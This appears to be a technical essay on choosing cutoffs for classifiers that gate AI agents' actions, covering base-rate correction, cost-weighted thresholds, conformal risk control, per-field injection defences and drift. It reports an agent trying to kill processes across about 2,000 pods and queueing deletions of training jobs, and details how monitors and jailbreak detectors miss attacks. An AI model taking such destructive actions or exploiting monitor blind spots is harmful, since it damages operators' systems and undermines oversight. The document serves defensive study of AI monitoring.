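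The code was the same, so the costs should have affected only the decision. But the stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, and not always in the same direction. Part of this was ordinary variation, since the models' answers also differed when they received an identical prompt twice. After subtracting that variation, Kudum and colleagues found a shift of 2 to 7 points, which was statistically clear for three of the four models. One model, from Mistral, sometimes gave the cutoff itself as its probability. It did this in 37 of 80 cases in one set, and never when the prompt left the cutoff out.

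With the high-cost prompt, all four models did worse than rejecting every change. They improved when the researchers asked for the probability under equal costs and applied the 10:1 rule in ordinary code. For the model with the largest loss, GPT-5.5 in Codex, the average loss per pair of changes fell from 3.74 to 1.08. Rejecting everything would have given an average loss of 1.00, so the models' probabilities still weren't accurate enough to identify changes that were safe to accept under the 10:1 rule.

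An instruction such as "err on the side of blocking" can work well for a scorer that returns only a verdict. If a developer wants a probability, it is better to ask the scorer for only that and account for how bad each kind of error would be when setting the gate's cutoff.

### Correcting for a new base rate

The cost-based cutoff only works if *p* is the probability of harm in actual use, so a developer has to correct scores that a higher base rate in training has inflated. The correction is simplest with odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*). By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an action is harmful equal the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the action itself:

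p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) × evidence

The evidence factor is how much more often such an action occurs among harmful actions than among acceptable ones. It doesn't depend on how common harmful actions are. A developer can therefore divide out the training base rate π and multiply by the new one, π′:

new odds = p/(1 − p) × (1 − π)/π × π′/(1 − π′)

If a scorer trained on equal numbers of harmful and acceptable actions gives an action a score of 0.9, the odds that the action is harmful are 9:1 under the training mix. The training odds were 1:1, so the evidence factor is 9. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful in use, the starting odds are 1:999, and multiplying by 9 gives 9:999, a probability of about 0.9%. At the same base rate, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and a score of 0.999 to 50%.

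A cutoff of 0.8 can also be read as an evidence factor of 4, if the scorer was trained with equal classes. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected odds are 4:999, so the cutoff would suit a developer who considers a miss about 250 times as bad as a false block. That judgement is far more plausible than the one implied by reading 0.8 as the probability of harm. But this reading can't justify the Codex cutoff, because a language model wrote that score and nobody has shown that it was calibrated at any base rate.

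Elkan's proof of the correction assumes that only the base rate changes, so harmful actions in use must resemble the harmful training examples, and acceptable actions must resemble the acceptable ones. The second condition can easily fail, as Abbasi and colleagues' results show. Their detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all designed to look suspicious. A developer who corrected only for the attack rate could still misestimate precision by a factor of three.

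### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 17% means about five false blocks for each correct one. Anthropic argues that a false block in Claude Code "costs a single retry". If so, the gate is worth having if stopping a harmful action is worth more than five retries. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, where precision is 2%, stopping a harmful action has to be worth more than about 48 retries.

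Many harmful actions easily pass that test. In one long session that Anthropic reports from its own offices, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a server cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The gate stopped the commands before they ran, and preventing that damage is clearly worth 48 retries.

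Axelsson's limit of 50% false alarms doesn't apply directly to a gate whose blocks go back to the agent. He set it for a security officer with other duties, who would soon stop investigating if most alarms were false, whereas an agent can try another route hundreds of times without getting tired. The limit does matter if the gate sends doubtful actions to a person, because each false alarm takes up human attention and makes the next real alarm easier to dismiss.

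A false block can make a whole task fail, not just delay it. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational attacks on agents that use tools, includes a defence called Policy-Guard, which requires steps such as explicit confirmation before certain calls. In 1,242 harmless episodes, Policy-Guard blocked 322 calls that the task authorised. It allowed 175 of them once the agent had completed the missing step, but never approved the other 147. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed. Some of them would have failed anyway, since total failures rose by only 83, from 91 without a defence to 174 with Policy-Guard.

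A few ruined tasks can account for most of the average harm from false blocks. If 95% of false blocks cause one retry and 5% ruin a task, which is as bad as 100 retries, the average false block is as bad as about six retries. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, stopping a harmful action then has to be worth about 29 retries to justify the gate, up from five if every false block caused only one retry.

A gate can be worth having and still have the wrong cutoff. Precision is an average over all blocks, including the obvious ones, while changing the cutoff affects only borderline cases. For example, Anthropic's error rates for Claude Code imply that, out of 100,000 actions of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, a gate without the second pass would stop about ten more harmful actions and about 8,100 more acceptable ones. This is roughly 780 false blocks for each extra harmful action stopped. Keeping the second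 pass is better if a miss does less harm than 780 false blocks, which is probably true of a deleted test file but may not be true of a deleted customer database.

### Different cutoffs for different actions

The harm from a miss varies greatly between actions, so a single cutoff will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a search that the agent can repeat with a transfer that nobody can reverse, each with a 20% chance of being wrong.

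The table below gives cutoffs for three invented cases. The last column applies the base-rate correction in reverse, assuming the scorer was trained on classes of equal size and the actual base rate is 1 in 1,000.

| Action | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Block above this probability | Score at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a scratch file | 3 | 25% | 0.997 |
| Force-push to a shared branch | 99 | 1% | 0.910 |
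| Delete a production database | 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.091 |

The gate blocks deletion of the scratch file only if the score indicates that harm is almost certain, but it allows deletion of the database only if the score gives strong evidence that the action is fine. In practice, the base rate would also differ between the rows, and a type of action that is more often harmful needs a lower cutoff on the same score.

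Zhang and colleagues instead score each action by multiplying the probability of failure by the size of the consequences. In a simulation with 120,000 actions in each of 20 rounds, they compared several ways of choosing which actions to check, all with the same computing budget. When the gate ranked actions by probability alone, 14.75% of runs ended with a harmful side effect. Ranking by probability times consequence reduced this to 5.82%. Ranking by consequence alone reduced it to 4.38%, but sent more actions to a person and completed fewer tasks. The researchers assumed how well each kind of check works, so the simulation supports the reasoning but doesn't show how much a real product would gain.

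Some products already treat types of action differently without using probabilities. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), the current Codex reviewer always denies actions it rates critical, which amounts to a cutoff of zero. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which makes sense if one miss there is as bad as thousands of retries.

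Some types of action need a different scorer because no cutoff would help. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system tested on 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and sending email. When one classifier judged every type of action, the system blocked 18 of them. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks, labelling each action a prompt injection with a confidence of 1.00, so even the highest cutoff would have blocked them. It had been trained on attack text, not tool calls. When the system sent the troublesome types to a different check, it blocked none of the 50. With so few actions, the true false-block rate could still be as high as 7%.

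Separate cutoffs also require more data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples a developer needs to show that at least 90% of the decisions a system acts on are correct. If 95% are actually correct, a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of passing this 90% test. With 50 groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If only 91% are actually correct, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. Cutoffs for a few broad types of action, such as reversible and irreversible, are therefore more realistic than a cutoff for every tool.

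### Why the base rate is hard to estimate

Harmful actions are so rare that even a large sample contains few of them. If reviewers labelled 10,000 random actions and found ten harmful ones, the 95% interval for the base rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With Anthropic's error rates, precision could then be from 10% to 28%. Researchers can use synthetic cases, like those Trębacz and colleagues used to test Codex, to measure how often a scorer misses harm, but not to estimate the base rate, because they choose how many harmful cases to include.

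Labelling mistakes can make the estimated base rate several times too high. If the true rate is 0.1% and reviewers wrongly call 1 in 200 acceptable actions harmful, they will report about 0.6%, six times the true rate. Such mistakes are likely because people disagree about borderline behaviour. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), annotators rated records of agents' behaviour from 0 to 5, and their agreement was 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A team that adopts Anthropic's strict view of authorisation will also count more harmful actions in the same traffic than one that objects only to serious damage.

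The gate's own block rate seems to offer a shortcut. If the gate blocks a share B of all judged actions, then B = πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for the base rate gives:

π = (B − F) / (R − F)

When the base rate is low, the share of actions blocked is close to the false positive rate, so a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the estimated base rate. Suppose the classifier blocks 0.5% of all actions and catches 83% of the ones it should block. If its false positive rate is 0.4%, the base rate is about 0.12%. If the false positive rate is 0.3%, the base rate is about 0.24%, and if it is 0.5%, the base rate is zero.

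The block rate is more useful for setting an upper limit on the base rate, which can't exceed the block rate divided by recall (B/R) even if every block is correct. If the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its staff's traffic includes every block, at most about 0.5% of those actions were harmful, assuming the 83% recall holds there. The 68% precision at a base rate of 1 in 100 would then be too high an estimate for Anthropic's own traffic.

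A rough range for the base rate is often enough to make a decision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Claude Code's second pass is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. At 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 7,800 times. A developer who thinks a miss is 200 times as bad as a false block should keep the second pass in either case.

If people have to review the blocked actions, the time they have may determine the cutoff. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a cutoff based on how many alerts a team can handle. Its detector had a precision of 97% to 99%, but only because 87% of the test runs were failures. If a classifier scores 10,000 actions a day and the team has time for 20 reviews, the false-block rate needs to be below about 0.2%, whatever the exact base rate. This limit keeps the reviewers' workload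 manageable, but it doesn't account for how many harmful actions the gate will miss.

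## Setting a cutoff from data, and what the guarantees cover

A developer who has decided how many false blocks to tolerate can find the matching cutoff without knowing the base rate. The usual method needs only a benign reference set, a stored sample of acceptable actions.

### A cutoff from acceptable actions

The developer collects actions from the traffic the gate will screen, and reviewers remove any that are harmful. The scorer then rates each remaining action with the same context it would have in deployment. The developer sorts the scores from highest to lowest and, for a false-block rate of 1%, puts the cutoff at the score that only 1% of the actions reach. With 10,000 actions, that is the 100th highest score, or the tenth highest for a rate of 0.1%.

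Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recommends this approach for security classifiers because attacks change quickly and are hard to list and label, while ordinary traffic is plentiful and changes more slowly. Berlin tested it on credit-card payments, not agent actions. Cutoffs set on 59,706 genuine payments flagged 1.02% of 139,315 other genuine payments when the target was 1%, and 0.1005% when it was 0.1%. With the 0.1% target, the detector caught 83% of the fraud, but meeting a false-alarm target doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch any fraud.

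The method needs finely spaced scores, because no cutoff can separate actions with the same score. Berlin avoided one common type of classifier because its highest scores were too bunched together to separate rates below about 0.1%.

Reviewers also need to remove harmful actions from the sample, because any that remain can raise the cutoff. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 supposedly acceptable actions are harmful and all 50 score near the top. Only 50 acceptable actions then reach the cutoff, the 100th highest score, so the false-block rate is about 0.5% instead of 1%. Users get fewer interruptions than planned, but the gate misses more harmful actions because the cutoff is higher than it needs to be. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) analyses this problem and corrects it by lowering the cutoff.

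### How many actions it takes

The false-block rate in a sample differs by chance from the true rate *p*. For *n* independent actions, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), or roughly √(p/n) when *p* is small. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations either way. To know *p* to within a fraction *r* of itself, the developer needs those two standard deviations to equal *rp*:

2√(p/n) = rp

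Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

For a rate of 0.1% known to within a quarter of its value, *p* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.25, so *n* is 4/(0.0625 × 0.001), or 64,000. The true rate is then probably between 0.075% and 0.125%. The table gives sample sizes for other targets.

| False-block rate | Known to within a half | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
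| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

In every row of the "within a quarter" column, about 64 acceptable actions score above the cutoff. The precision of the estimate depends on that number, not on the total sample size.

The rule assumes the actions are independent. If most of the 64 come from three sessions that used the same unlisted server, the sample contains little more information than three separate cases would.

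Lin and colleagues avoid this problem in DreamGuard by counting runs instead of actions. They take the highest score in each safe run and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α and *n* safe runs, the cutoff is the *k*th value, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 runs and a 5% target, *k* is 95, and five of the 99 runs reach the cutoff. Each run counts once, however many of its steps would set off an alarm, so similarity between steps in the same run doesn't matter.

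With fewer than 19 runs and a 5% target, *k* is larger than *n*. Lin and colleagues then use the highest score they have, which no longer guarantees the target rate. Their test of the cutoffs was also small. DreamGuard's false-alarm rate on its own benchmark was 3.7%, or 1/27, and the other guards' rates on that benchmark are also multiples of 1/27. The test therefore apparently had 27 safe runs, and DreamGuard raised a false alarm on one of them. The 95% confidence interval for DreamGuard's false-alarm rate is 0.7% to 18%.

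### Limiting one error and minimising the other

Choosing the lowest cutoff that respects a limit on false blocks is an example of Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and minimizes the other within that limit. For a given scorer, any higher cutoff would catch no more harmful actions and might catch fewer.

This cutoff doesn't depend on the base rate, unlike one that minimises the total number of errors. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) compares the two in an example where the scores of each class follow a bell curve. When the class to be flagged is twice as common as the other, the error-minimising cutoff wrongly flags 25.7% of the other class, while the Neyman–Pearson cutoff stays at its 5% limit. When harm is rare, the error-minimising cutoff instead lets too many harmful items through, because flagging almost nothing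 produces few errors in total. If 1 item in 1,000 were harmful in the same example, it would catch less than 1% of the harmful items, while the Neyman–Pearson cutoff would still catch about 64%.

When a developer chooses a cutoff that just meets a false positive limit on sample data, the true false positive rate exceeds that limit about half the time, because the sample rate is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* with 1,000 simulated data sets. They set a cutoff on each so that at most 5% of the sample was wrongly flagged, but only about half of the cutoffs had true rates within 5%.

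Their remedy is to leave a margin. Suppose the gate would block *m* of the *n* acceptable actions in the sample. The chance that the true false-block rate exceeds the limit α is at most:

Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to m

This sum is the probability of seeing *m* or fewer blocks if the true rate were exactly α. The developer takes the largest *m* that keeps it below a chosen risk, such as 5%. With 1,000 acceptable actions and a 1% limit, the gate may block at most four of them, rather than ten. With 64,000 actions and a 0.1% limit, it may block at most 50, rather than 64, so the margin is proportionally smaller in a large sample.

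In the smallest usable sample, *m* is zero and the cutoff lies above every acceptable score. The sum is then (1 − α)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299 for a 1% limit, or 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

### Why the miss rate stays uncertain

Tong and colleagues intend the limit for the worse error, which in their cancer example is telling a sick patient they are healthy. By the same reasoning, many developers would want to limit missed harmful actions and, within that limit, minimise false blocks. The mathematics is the same, but the sample has to consist of harmful actions.

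Real harmful actions are hard to collect. A developer needs at least 59 to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 299,000 actions to find 299 harmful ones. Even if Claude Code's scorer had blocked all 52 of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below 5.6%.

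Tong and colleagues faced the same shortage with historical data on mass killings by states. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations came before the start of a mass killing. Their method uses half of the rare cases to train the classifier and the other half to set the cutoff. With only 30 cases for setting it, no cutoff can guarantee a miss rate below about 7% with 90% confidence. They suggested a 20% limit on the miss rate for a forecaster willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the cases where no mass killing followed.

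Developers can generate as many synthetic attacks as they like, but a miss rate measured on them applies only to attacks that resemble them. A typical gate's miss rate is therefore poorly known, even though its false-block rate is well measured.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A developer who wants to weigh the costs of the two errors needs a different procedure, probability calibration. It also starts from scored and labelled actions, but both harmful and acceptable ones. Berlin describes two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

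probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where *s* is the raw score and the developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels. With only two numbers to estimate, it can work with few harmful examples, but it gives wrong probabilities if the true relationship has a different shape.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. Suppose actions scoring 20, 40, 60 and 80 are acceptable, harmful, acceptable and harmful. As probabilities of harm, these outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the second and third are in the wrong order. The method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A real fit would use thousands of actions and produce a staircase with many steps. Where harmful examples are scarce, each step is estimated from very few of them.

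Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression makes the scorer better at distinguishing harmful actions. Platt scaling keeps actions in the same order, so every cutoff on the new scale corresponds to one on the old scale. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two actions.

If harmful actions become rarer, a cutoff based on acceptable actions can stay where it is, but a calibrated probability needs correcting. Berlin uses isotonic regression for the first kind of cutoff, converting each score into the share of acceptable traffic that scores at least that high. This keeps the scale fixed when a developer retrains the model.

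### CORA's limit on harm

Conformal risk control finds a cutoff that meets a target for the average loss on the next, unseen case. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Its scorer, the Guardian, rates the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 1, given the user's goal and the screen. If the score is at or below the cutoff, the action runs. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, aborts the action, asks the user to confirm it or tells the agent to reconsider.

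The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and runs, and 0 in every other case, so a false block adds nothing. To set the cutoff, the researchers take *n* labelled actions that they did not use for training. They choose the highest cutoff that satisfies

(harmful actions that would run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 1,075 labelled actions and a target of 5%, the right-hand side allows 0.05 × 1,076, or 53.8. The cutoff can therefore let at most 52 of the harmful actions through.

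The added 1 counts the next action, whose label is still unknown, as harmful and allowed to run. The proof in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) starts with the cutoff a developer could choose if they knew that label, which is the highest one that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 actions within α. This cutoff doesn't depend on the order of the actions. If every order is equally likely, the last action's expected loss at this cutoff is therefore the average, which is at most α. A developer who doesn't know the label has to assume the worst, which can only make the cutoff stricter, so the expected loss stays within α.

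Data are exchangeable if every order is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states exchangeability as the main assumption about the data and adds that the scoring model must stay fixed. The scores don't have to be probabilities, or even accurate. But exchangeability is hard to satisfy with agents. Consecutive actions in a run are related, so Feng and colleagues kept each run whole when they divided their data. Blocking an action also changes what the agent proposes next. If future actions differ from the labelled ones, the bound may no longer hold.

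On 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% target, conformal risk control set the cutoff at 0.952. About 90% of the proposed actions ran, and 2.42% of all proposed actions were harmful and ran. With a fixed cutoff of 0.9, the figures were 89% and 1.86%. The procedure made the gate more lenient because the target allowed more harm than the fixed cutoff let through. Feng and colleagues count this as an improvement, since more actions run within the limit. That is an improvement only if it is acceptable for up to 5% of proposed actions to be harmful and run, which seems high for an agent that can make payments.

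In another experiment with the same cutoff and target, harmful actions that ran made up 5.67% of the total. A true rate of 5% could produce that figure by chance, but chance can't easily explain the increase from 2.42%. The share of actions that ran also rose, from 89.95% to 93.30%. If both experiments used the same 1,075 actions, 36 more ran in the second, and the number of harmful ones that ran rose by 35. Most likely, the second experiment included actions that the Guardian had stopped and the Diagnostician then released. The mathematical bound covers only the Guardian's decision, so a later step that releases actions can push the rate of harmful actions above it.

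### What the bound promises

The bound limits the number of harmful actions that run, as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues state that a target of 1% keeps the harmful share of "autonomous actions" to 1% on average, but their formula doesn't support a claim that strong. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the gate runs 100 of them, and ten of those are harmful. The loss is 10/1,000, or 1%, which meets the target, but 10% of the actions that ran were harmful.

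A gate that blocks nothing also meets the target if the base rate is already below it. On the 150 tasks in Feng and colleagues' Phone-Harm benchmark that are designed to lead agents into harm, the phone agent AutoGLM took harmful actions in 3.58% of steps with no gate, so it would have met a 5% target by itself. With CORA, this rate, which is the one the bound limits, was slightly worse at 4.37%. CORA was still a real improvement in that it executed far more of the steps (80% compared with 44%), and the harmful share of executed steps fell from 6.4% to 5.3%.

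The problem is worse in ordinary traffic. If 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, a gate that blocks nothing meets targets of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. To ensure that the gate catches 90% of harmful actions, the developer would need a target of 0.01%.

Such a low target needs a large sample. Even if the cutoff stops every harmful action in the sample, the left-hand side of CORA's formula is 1/(n + 1), so nobody can certify a target below that with *n* actions. With 1,075 actions, the lowest possible target is 0.093%. A target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 labelled actions. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten of those would be harmful, and the cutoff would have to stop them all. With 99,999 actions, about 100 would be harmful, and the cutoff could let nine through.

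Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a guarantee closer to what a user would expect, which limits the error rate among the outputs that a system lets through. If the base rate μ is above the target α, any system that meets the target has to hold back at least this share of outputs:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A perfect scorer would reach this minimum by holding back only bad outputs. With a base rate of 5% and a target of 1%, it would hold back about 4% of outputs, and a realistic scorer would have to hold back more. If the base rate is below the target, the minimum is zero. Kotte therefore advises measuring the base rate before trying to certify anything. In tests on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target. This was largely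 because the models' error rates were too high for the targets.

CORA's bound is also an average over many possible samples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average covers both the labelled data and the next case. A developer has only one sample, and the cutoff set from it may give a true rate above the target. With 1,075 actions and a 5% target, the true rate for a given cutoff would usually be between 3.7% and 6.3%. Kotte's guarantee instead holds with a stated probability for the developer's own sample, much like Tong and colleagues' margin.

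The bound also does not limit false blocks. On MobileRisk, another benchmark for phone agents, CORA flagged 76% of the unsafe cases but 54% of the safe ones too.

### Separate cutoffs for different fields

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group of cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem within a single tool call. For example, a call to send an email has fields for the recipient, the body and any attachments. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body, but it should never decide the recipient. The researchers count a field as violated when untrusted text changes it against the user's intent.

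Suppose a developer limits violations to a share α of all fields, and one type of field makes up a share *p* of the total. If every violation occurs in that type, its violation rate can be as high as α/*p*. In the researchers' data, about 12% of fields were targets, such as recipients and accounts, so a 1% limit over all fields allows violations in up to about 8% of targets.

The worst case occurred on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool outputs. A single cutoff with a 10% limit let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but it allowed every attacked target field.

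Rahman and colleagues apply CORA's formula separately to each role a field can have, such as target, credential, command or content. Each role has its own labelled examples, limit and cutoff. If a payment's account number scores above its cutoff, the gate can restore the account the user gave and leave the amount unchanged. If it has no trusted value to restore, it blocks the call or asks someone. With a 1% limit on targets, violations averaged between 0% and 0.3% across six models. Methods with a single cutoff either had violation rates as high as 21.2% or met the limit but completed far fewer tasks.

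Splitting the data makes the minimum sample size harder to meet. Each model had 145 to 531 target fields for setting the cutoff, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credential fields, for which the lowest possible limit is 1/23, or 4.3%. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified the group at 1%. The pooled limit can again hide a higher violation rate in one group. If credentials were 5% of the pool, a 1% limit on the pool would allow violations in up to 20% of credentials. The researchers observed no credential violations, but they report credentials as controlled in their tests, not as certified.

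The protection also reduced task completion. Without a defence, the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks and 39.7% of attacks succeeded. Separate cutoffs reduced successful attacks to zero, but interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields. Task completion fell to 9.9% when the gate rejected flagged calls, and to 25.2% when it restored trusted values. A simpler defence with a fixed cutoff let 2.1% of attacks succeed and interfered with 6.6% of harmless fields. With trusted values restored, agents using that defence completed 32.3% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues calculated these figures from recorded runs, so the results don't show how an agent would have adapted to a block.

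A poor scorer can satisfy the guarantee by blocking more. In one test, the attacker's exact wording no longer appeared in the text the scorer read, and the scorer's AUROC fell to 0.39, worse than guessing. After the researchers reset the cutoff on examples of the new attack, the violation rate was 0.04%, within the 2% limit, but the gate interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

The limits also depend on how common attacks are. In the researchers' data, attackers had tried to change 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they had tried to change only 1 in 1,000, violations would stay below 1% without a gate. Rahman and colleagues describe an alternative that sets the cutoff using only attacked fields, which limits the miss rate however rare attacks become. A developer would need at least 99 attacked fields for a 1% limit on average, or about 300 for one that holds with 95% confidence. Benchmarks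 can supply that many because their creators write the attacks, but the limit applies to real attacks only if they are exchangeable with those in the benchmark.

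## Drift when the traffic changes

A cutoff set from a sample of actions keeps its error rates only while new actions resemble that sample. The traffic can change even if the agent, the scorer and the cutoff stay the same, and three kinds of change have different effects.

The inputs change when the agent starts proposing actions that the sample didn't contain. A company might connect the agent to a new ticketing tool, open an office whose staff write their requests in Portuguese, or let sessions run overnight. The base rate changes when harmful actions become more or less common but look the same as before, for instance because an attacker plants the same instructions in ten times as many web pages. The rule changes when the correct decision about the same action changes, for instance because the company now forbids agents to push code to a public repository, which it allowed last month.

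Let *x* be an action with its context, and *y* be whether it is harmful. A change of inputs alters p(x) but not p(y | x), the probability that a given action is harmful. A change of base rate alters p(y) but not p(x | y), the mix of actions within each group, harmful or acceptable. A change of rule alters p(y | x), even if p(x) stays the same.

The table shows how each change affects a hypothetical gate that checks 10,000 actions a month. In the "new tool" column, 1,000 acceptable actions use the tool and the gate blocks 5% of them. In the "new rule" column, the company forbids 200 pushes that the gate still allows.

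| | Before | Ten times as many attacks | New tool | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 100 | 10 | 210 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 8 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 40 | 40 | 86 | 40 |
| False-block rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 96% |
| Precision | 17% | 67% | 9% | 17% |

If only the base rate changes, precision changes but the false positive and false negative rates don't. Abbasi and colleagues relied on this when they calculated precision at attack rates they hadn't tested. AUROC also stays the same, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. But with ten times as many harmful actions, the gate lets 20 run instead of two, and a score that used to equal the probability of harm is too low until the developer applies the odds correction.

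A change in inputs can raise or lower either error rate, and it usually changes AUROC and precision too. In the table's example, the new tool causes only false blocks.

The new rule doesn't change any scores or blocks, so the gate's log looks the same as last month's even though the miss rate has risen from 20% to 96%. AUROC has also fallen, but nobody can measure that without relabelling the pushes. If the company had relaxed a rule instead, false blocks would have risen, and the log wouldn't have shown that either.

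In real traffic, several things often change at once. A wave of new attacks raises the base rate, and it may also change the miss rate if the attacks look different from the old ones. People who adapt to a scorer also change its inputs, because they keep using whatever gets through.

### New tools, new wording and longer sessions

Abbasi and colleagues simulated an agent acquiring new tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names from two of their trained detectors, without changing the cutoffs. With every name hidden, one detector flagged 65.7% of harmless sessions, up from 19.2%, and the other flagged 73.7%, up from 4.5%.

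The second detector represents every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder. No training session contained an unfamiliar tool, so the detector was never trained on the placeholder, which in practice raised its scores. When the researchers retrained the detector with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by the placeholder, it flagged between 5.3% and 7.0% of harmless sessions however many names they hid, but its ranking still got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.943 to 0.794.

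Detectors that read tool names as ordinary text avoid the placeholder, but their scores still drift. One such detector flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions in the kinds of work it had trained on. In kinds of work left out of training, it flagged 4.6% to 10.6% of harmless sessions in medicine, coding and web browsing, and its recall fell from about 80% to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. The same rule for setting the cutoff therefore made the detector too strict in some settings and too lenient in others. These detectors score the records of finished sessions, most of them synthetic, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a gate that scores one action at a time would perform.

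New wording alone can change the error rates. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that is meant to catch instructions spreading from one agent to the next. It compares an email agent's reply with the emails the agent has read. For each of two language models, Xiao chose a cutoff that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. On the same four types of task with new request templates and email formats, the detector flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%). Half of the tasks asked the agent to quote or reuse an email, which produces the overlap the detector looks for, so an ordinary inbox would probably cause fewer false alarms.

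Longer inputs can change a score even if the added text is harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Each probe scores every token of a prompt and combines the results into one number. The researchers set the cutoffs on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts padded with source code to more than 900,000 tokens on average.

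A probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones, because the harmless code diluted the few harmful lines. A probe that used the highest token scores missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of harmless short ones. A longer prompt gives such a probe more chances of a high score by accident, just as a longer run gives a gate more chances of a false block. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cutoff, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

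Kramár and colleagues reduced both problems with a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missed 3.0% of long attacks.

An agent's transcript grows with every step, so a scorer that reads all of it may drift within a single session. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests of seven monitors on agent sessions of up to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short sessions predicted the drop.

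### From curated prompts to real users

The most detailed test of whether a cutoff survives a change of inputs concerns prompts, not actions. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied four detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. All four detectors use the model's internal state:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
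- GradSafe compares gradients, which measure how the model's weights would change in response to the prompt.
- HiddenDetect looks for activity associated with refusing.
- The linear probe is the kind described earlier, trained on MTK's reference prompts.

The researchers ran each detector on four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, with twelve families of attack. They set every cutoff to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the cutoffs to 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, which real users had typed into a chatbot.

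| False alarms on ToxicChat, target 5% | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

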